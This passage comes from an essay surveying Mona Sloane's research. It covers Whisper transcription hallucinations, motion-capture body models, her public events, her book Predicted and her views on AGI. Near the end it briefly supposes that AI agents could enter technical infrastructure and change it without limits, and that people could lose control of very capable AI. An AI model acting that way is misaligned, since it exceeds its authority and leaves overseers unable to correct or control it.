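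Invented text often changes from one run to the next, so to find it they ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and had a program flag cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

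Manual checks confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these segments went wrong in only one run, so 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or about 1.2%, contained inventions. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% had false signs of authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one case, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a speaker's description of the rescue of a father and a cat.

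Transcripts of speakers with aphasia, the people most likely to need help with writing, contained more invented text than those of the control group. Koenecke and colleagues connect this with silence, since invented text was more common when a larger share of a recording contained no voice. Segments from people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, while those from the control group averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words.

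The rate of 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings, because the method would miss any invention that came out the same both times, as a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching!" easily could. But people with aphasia account for more than half of the recorded time, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary dictation. The researchers also did not test Whisper in a clinic. Healthcare Brew (2024) and other news outlets nevertheless concentrated on medicine, where a made-up sentence could end up in a patient's record. Schellmann co-wrote an Associated Press report that October about hospitals' use of the tool, so the report was not entirely independent of the study.

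Later researchers found the same fault in newer versions, mostly by giving Whisper audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues got text from the large-v3 version for 40.3% of such inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same version. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on which sounds are used. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.4% for recordings of people talking, but both support Koenecke's explanation that Whisper tends to fill silence with text.

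Researchers have found ways to reduce the fault. Aparin and colleagues lowered their figure to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss. But these fixes help only users whose transcription service adopts them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers train other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass the fault on to them.

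Sloane and her co-authors returned to AphasiaBank in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They tested six commercial services, including Whisper, with transcripts from October 2023. The usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of words a service replaces, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. On every service, it was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Microsoft had the highest error rate for speakers with aphasia, at 17% compared with 9% for the control group, and Rev AI had the lowest, at 12% compared with 6%.

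A word error rate gives the same weight to a harmless extra word and a word from an invented threat, so the researchers recommend reporting invented text separately. They also point out that auditors "clean" transcripts before counting errors, such as by deleting "um" and repeated words, without asking speakers whether they want this. They surveyed seven members of an aphasia group at Boston University about their preferences. That sample is too small to represent people with aphasia in general, but most auditors don't ask speakers at all.

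Sloane's role in both studies is unclear. She is the last author of *Careless Whisper*, a position that, according to her CV, usually goes to the senior academic who oversees the research. But Koenecke led that study and is the last author of the follow-up. Sorting the inventions by theme resembles the coding in Sloane's thesis, but that is not evidence that she did it.

### Standard bodies in motion capture

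The Whisper researchers could compare each transcript with one made by a person. Motion capture, which records how bodies move, has no equally good reference, because nobody can look inside a moving person to check. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus et al., 2024) examined what engineers use instead. Its first two authors are Emma Harvey and Hauke Sandhaus of Cornell. Sloane, Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Emanuel Moss, by then at Intel, contributed equally to leading the paper, the research design and the analysis.

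A motion capture system uses cameras or skin sensors to record the position of the body's surface. From this, software calculates where the bones are and divides the body into segments such as the thigh and the calf. Calculating the force on a knee also requires the mass and centre of gravity of each segment. A living person's thigh can't be weighed, so the software estimates these values with formulas based on measurements such as height and weight.

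Researchers produced the formulas by weighing real body parts. In an influential study for the US Air Force, which wanted better cockpits, a researcher named Dempster dismembered the bodies of eight older white men. Other early work also relied on men, most of them white and slim or athletic. The choice made some sense for designing cockpits at the time, but engineers applied the resulting models to people of every shape, and some of those models are still in use.

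The five authors traced this history through 278 papers, from the 1930s to the present, on measuring bodies and checking motion capture systems. They treated measurement as a social practice and examined which errors researchers worried about in each period. Until about 1980, researchers worried mainly about differences between repeated measurements and mistakes in estimating body segments. Over the next two decades, they turned to badly placed markers and skin that moves over bone. Those are real problems, but solving them does not show whether the original bodies were a good basis for everyone else.

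The usual way of validating a new system does not show it either. Researchers compare the system with an older one they regard as the gold standard. If both rely on the same model of the body, they can agree closely and still both be wrong.

This matters for safety because sports scientists and employers use motion capture to judge who is at risk of injury. Suppose a formula puts a woman's thigh at 8 kilograms when it weighs 10. The force needed to accelerate it is proportional to its mass, so the software would underestimate that force by a fifth and might miss a movement that strains the joint. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the product had passed validation.

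The numbers in that example are invented, and the review does not establish how large such errors are in current products. Finding out would require measuring many different bodies, for instance with medical scans, and comparing the results with the software's assumptions. The review covers only work in English, and none of its authors is mainly a motion capture researcher. They also note that they are all white and that "our bodies look like the ones that motion capture was designed for".

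Even so, the historical approach works better here than it did for hiring software, because the measurements of those eight men went directly into models of the body, and an auditor can use the history of those measurements to decide what to test. Sloane, the first author, continued the work with Jacobs and Moss in "Making Bodies", a 2025 conference paper on the assumptions behind the design and validation of motion capture.

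## Public events, editing, policy work and the book Predicted

Sloane has also tried to reach people who don't read conference papers. Since spring 2019 she has run Co-Opting AI, a series of free public events whose name repeats the call that closed her 2018 blog post. At each event, Sloane and a few people who know a particular area of life, such as food, debt or libraries, discuss how AI affects it.

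The series began at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, and two research groups at UVA, the Sloane Lab and the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, now host it too. The institute's list of past events, *Co-Opting AI*, has 52 entries from March 2019 to April 2026, but omits an event on libraries that the institute announced for November 2025. The institute later announced an event on archives for September 2026. Many early topics were broad, such as work and justice, while recent ones include taxes, insurance and museums.

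The three guests at the food event on 10 March 2020 were Gillian Gualtieri, a sociologist with a fellowship in NYU's food studies department; Zenia Kish of the University of Tulsa, a member of a research project on food and farming technologies from Silicon Valley; and Wythe Marschall, a Harvard doctoral student writing an ethnography of New York start-ups that grow crops indoors. They were to discuss what future the designers of food technology have in mind and whether that technology reinforces or challenges privilege. According to the Institute for Public Knowledge's *Tonight’s Event is Now Virtual*, NYU's new health precautions ruled out an audience that day, so the speakers streamed their conversation and took questions on Twitter.

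For the event on debt in May 2025, Sloane invited Simone Browne, who studies the surveillance of Black life, and Erie Meyer, until recently chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. The agency's new leaders had just dismissed Meyer's team, and Meyer had filed an affidavit in federal court about the danger of mass data deletion at the bureau. The Institute for Public Knowledge announced a discussion of how AI's predictions are tied to the way society classifies people and allocates resources, a theme Sloane's book took up a year later.

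By the standards of her work on participation washing, these events inform the public without giving it a say in any AI system, but they aren't presented as doing more. It is harder to tell how far they reach beyond people who already follow the subject.

### Public Books and the book series

Since 2019 Sloane has edited the technology section of Public Books, an online magazine in which scholars write for general readers. Her essay there, also called "Co-Opting AI", starts from Alan Turing's question of whether machines can think. She observes that AI has entered phones, schools and the welfare system, though it remains unclear what AI is.

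The Co-Opting AI book series extends the events into print. In the University of California Press' *Q&A with Mona Sloane, Editor of New Co-Opting AI Book Series* (2023), Sloane says she wants short books for anyone interested in a topic such as agriculture, even if they have no particular interest in AI. Academics, journalists, activists and policymakers can all propose books, in pitches of up to 500 words.

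So far the series seems to have produced one book, Sloane's own *Predicted*. The distributor Ingram Academic's listing (2026) places it in the series and dates it to 12 May 2026. The next title in the University of California Press' *Co-Opting AI* catalogue is *AI at the Table*, a book about automation in the food system by Sarah-Louise Ruder and Kelly Bronson, due in February 2027. That is a slow start for a series of short books. The plan was for each volume to cover one area of life, but *Predicted* reads more like a general introduction to the volumes that are supposed to follow.

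### Procurement, risk management and student councils

Some of Sloane's policy work concerns procurement, or how organisations choose and buy products. She worked on a primer on AI procurement in 2021, and the engineering association IEEE has a related standard. A city buying software can ask for test results and access for auditors before it signs, but afterwards it has only the rights in the contract. A primer can explain these choices to buyers, and a standard can give them requirements to copy into a contract, but buyers don't have to follow either.

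Sloane also co-chaired a workshop on human and organisational factors in AI risk management at the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The other chair was Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on how people use computers. Her study of recruiters shows why the topic matters, since some of them work around their software. Workshops at the Academies produce a record of what the speakers said but, unlike formal studies there, no joint recommendations, so their influence on policy is indirect.

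In *The Future With AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast UVA Data Points, Sloane describes a planned student technology council, an elected body that would advise UVA's administration and faculty on innovation, data governance and buying digital systems. Her lab is working on it with the university's vice provost for online education and digital innovation. She argues that universities have treated students as consumers of these systems, although the data students leave behind could be used in five, ten or fifteen years to predict things about them.

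Because its members would be elected, the council would have more legitimacy than a panel the administration picks. But it would only advise, so participation washing could still happen. The council would have more influence if it saw contracts before the university signed them and if the administration had to respond publicly to its advice.

### From social infrastructure to the prediction paradigm

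Sloane calls *Predicted* her theory of AI, based on almost ten years of work on the subject. She starts from the idea that AI has become infrastructure. People rarely think about water pipes until they fail, and she thinks the same is now true of AI, which filters email, steadies the picture in a video call and influences who gets a loan or a university place. Configuring Light had made a similar point about street lighting.

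Sloane calls AI a social infrastructure because it affects how people relate to one another and to institutions such as banks, schools and employers. The term is usually more positive. For example, the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab described libraries as "vital social infrastructure" when the sociologist Eric Klinenberg, who directs the Institute for Public Knowledge, joined the Co-Opting AI event on libraries. Anyone can walk into a library and complain to the staff, but people often don't know that an AI system has ranked them, which is part of what worries Sloane.

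In *“Predicted” Author Mona Sloane on AI’s Vision for Society*, Sloane (2026) calls prediction the design principle of all AI, from rule-based programs to chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). A spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be junk. A chatbot estimates which fragment of a word should come next, adds it and repeats the process.

To predict something about a person, a system also has to classify them. It groups them with people in its data who are similar in some respect, such as income or work history, and uses what happened to those people as a guide. According to a summary of *Predicted* (University of California Press), Sloane builds her framework around classification, prediction and linearity.

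Linearity here means the assumption that the past leads along a single line to a single future, and is unrelated to linear equations. *A dangerous proposition*, an excerpt from the book, contrasts this assumption with an older and more modest use of prediction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote in 1966 that quantitative concepts arise from people's practice of applying numbers to nature. Sloane reads him as treating prediction as a tool, which helped engineers work out how materials would behave and so build aeroplanes and telephones. She argues that AI has turned this tool into a principle for organising society.

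Sloane calls that change the prediction paradigm. Institutions come to favour calculated probabilities over other kinds of judgement, and people stop debating which future they want because it seems already settled. She calls this "the biggest risk of AI". She distinguishes this concern from two better-known criticisms, that AI is merely hype and that it is chiefly a means of surveillance and capitalist extraction. She calls the second criticism "myopic". In her thesis she had raised much the same objection to scholars of architecture who began with a critique of capitalism.

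Sloane then argues for collective governance, reasoning that if AI consists of social arrangements, people can change them. She suggests asking "What is social about AI?" about every layer, from chip production to the institutions that use the models, to find questions about the future that somebody has already settled and reopen them. In the UVA School of Data Science's May 2026 interview, *Predicted*, she says she hopes readers will see AI as something they can shape. The publisher's essay does not explain who would take part in this governance, what would happen if they disagreed, or how Sloane would respond to a community that debated the matter and chose more prediction.

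The argument depends heavily on the word "prediction", which has two meanings. In everyday speech, a prediction is about the future, but in machine learning it can be an estimate of any unknown value, such as whether a message that has already arrived is spam. Sloane writes that AI "deals in futures", which is true of software that forecasts how well an applicant will do a job but not of software that transcribes speech. She raised the same problem with the word "bias" in 2018.

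Rule-based AI fits the theory least well. A program that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence calculates no probabilities. If its rule counts as a prediction because whoever wrote it predicted that unlicensed nurses would do harm, then almost any rule is a prediction.

Linearity raises a similar difficulty, because a probability leaves more than one outcome open. Someone with a 70% chance of repaying a loan may still default. Sloane's argument is more convincing where an institution turns the probability into a yes-or-no decision.

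### A blocked payment

In the excerpt, Sloane mentions that she has to accept automated fraud detection to bank online. Such software typically learns from past payments, some of them fraudulent. It compares each new payment with them and gives it a score, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the software blocks 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Of 100,000 payments, it would block 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 92% of the blocked payments would be legitimate. A higher threshold for blocking would spare many honest customers but let more fraud through.

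The choice of threshold affects how harm is divided between victims of fraud and customers who have done nothing wrong, though the choice looks technical. The bank sets the threshold without consulting either group. Customers with unusual habits, such as sending money abroad, may bear more of the harm than others.

This is good support for Sloane's claim that infrastructure can settle a question before anyone has debated it. It is weaker support for her claim about the future, because most customers would probably choose fraud detection if asked, and the bank can release a payment it blocked by mistake.

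Hiring fits the larger claim better. An applicant whom the software rejects gets no chance to prove it wrong, and the employer doesn't learn of the mistake. If the employer trains the next version on the people it hired, the error can persist. Carnap's kind of prediction doesn't have this problem, because a metal wing behaves the same whatever engineers expect.

### Reception

*Predicted* does not seem to have had a full independent review yet. The publisher prints four endorsements from established scholars, including Klinenberg and the sociologist Allison Pugh, who calls the book a must-read. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, praises its account of how AI treats correlations as signs of causes.

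Much of the public discussion of the book has also been among Sloane's colleagues. The Cavalier Daily's *Mona Sloane joins U.Va. Law for a discussion of her book* (2026) covers a panel at UVA's law school on 10 September. The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab had announced Jenny Davis, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman as speakers and Danielle Citron as one of the hosts. Davis, Martin and Citron are on the advisory board of Sloane's book series. The Institute for Public Knowledge's *Book Talk* advertised a discussion at NYU on 14 September with Pugh and Charlton McIlwain, a scholar of race and digital media.

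The most direct challenge came from Reid Blackman, host of the podcast *Ethical Machines*. In *AI is Social Infrastructure*, Blackman (2026) disputes whether AI is infrastructure and whether its predictions differ fundamentally from those people have always made. The point about prediction has some merit, since loan officers also judged applicants by how similar people had behaved.

One answer is scale. Different loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. If many lenders use the same model, they may all reject the same person. Sloane makes a related point in the UVA podcast, calling AI a "scaling instrument" for bureaucratic decisions. But scale is a difference of degree, and it supports rules against relying too widely on one model more clearly than it supports a theory about society's view of time.

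Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, also wrote "Why AI Needs Sociology" with Sloane. The title fits the main idea of *Predicted*, that if AI is a social arrangement, people trained to study such arrangements should help design and regulate it. Sloane had already made this case in 2018. A sceptic could reply that members of every discipline think others need it. The claim is more persuasive when sociologists help find a fault that engineers missed, such as the narrow range of bodies on which motion capture was based.

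### AGI, data centres and catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all intellectual work as well as people, has little place in Sloane's theory. She has long been wary of how people talk about it. In the publisher's interview of 2023, she said the conversation about AI swung between utopia and dystopia, with fears of a "robot takeover" at one extreme. In 2024 she published a paper on AI hype with Emanuel Moss and the philosopher David Danks. In the UVA interview of May 2026, she said she wrote *Predicted* partly because she saw the debate "being wrapped up in doom or boom" when it needed a more sober analysis.

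Her most pointed essay, from September 2026, is about the disputes that plans for huge data centres had set off across the United States. She writes that people used to talk about AGI, which she calls "allegedly inevitable, but always-in-the-future", and worry about "robot overlords". Now they worry about electricity bills, noise and the value of their homes. "That is a good thing," she says, and she hopes these arguments will lead to deeper ones about what AI is for.

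Sloane does not argue there that AGI is impossible or that very capable AI would be safe. In the UVA podcast, she notes that researchers disagree about whether language models will lead to AGI. She also describes agents that have access to people's messages, email and calendars and that, if nobody sets limits, can get into technical infrastructure and make changes on their own. People who fear losing control of AI worry about something similar. The phrase "always-in-the-future" suggests a promise that never gets closer to being met, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly AI improved in 2026.

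Many people who build AI think more capable systems need safeguards of their own. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of producing its successors.

The main reason to act early is that some failures may be impossible to correct. A town can measure the noise from a data centre and make the owner reduce it, but if people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not be able to regain it. Sloane's point that people notice infrastructure only when it breaks is a reason to look for such failures in advance.

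The two concerns conflict less than the essay suggests. Anyone who asks for a slower pace assumes the pace can be chosen, and Sloane likewise insists that the future of AI is not fixed. Some measures, such as giving independent inspectors access to a company's systems, would address both concerns.

The two issues compete for attention, since a legislature that spends its time on superintelligence may never get to hiring software. Sloane and the letter's signatories also differ over who should decide. The signatories work in the industry and appealed to a national government, while Sloane wants students and local communities to have a say.

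Sloane calls the loss of debate about the future "the biggest risk of AI", but to show this she would have to compare it with a catastrophe, and she does not do so in the essay. She may distrust comparisons that rely on estimated probabilities, but people can prepare for a disaster without knowing how likely it is, as they do when they fit a smoke alarm.
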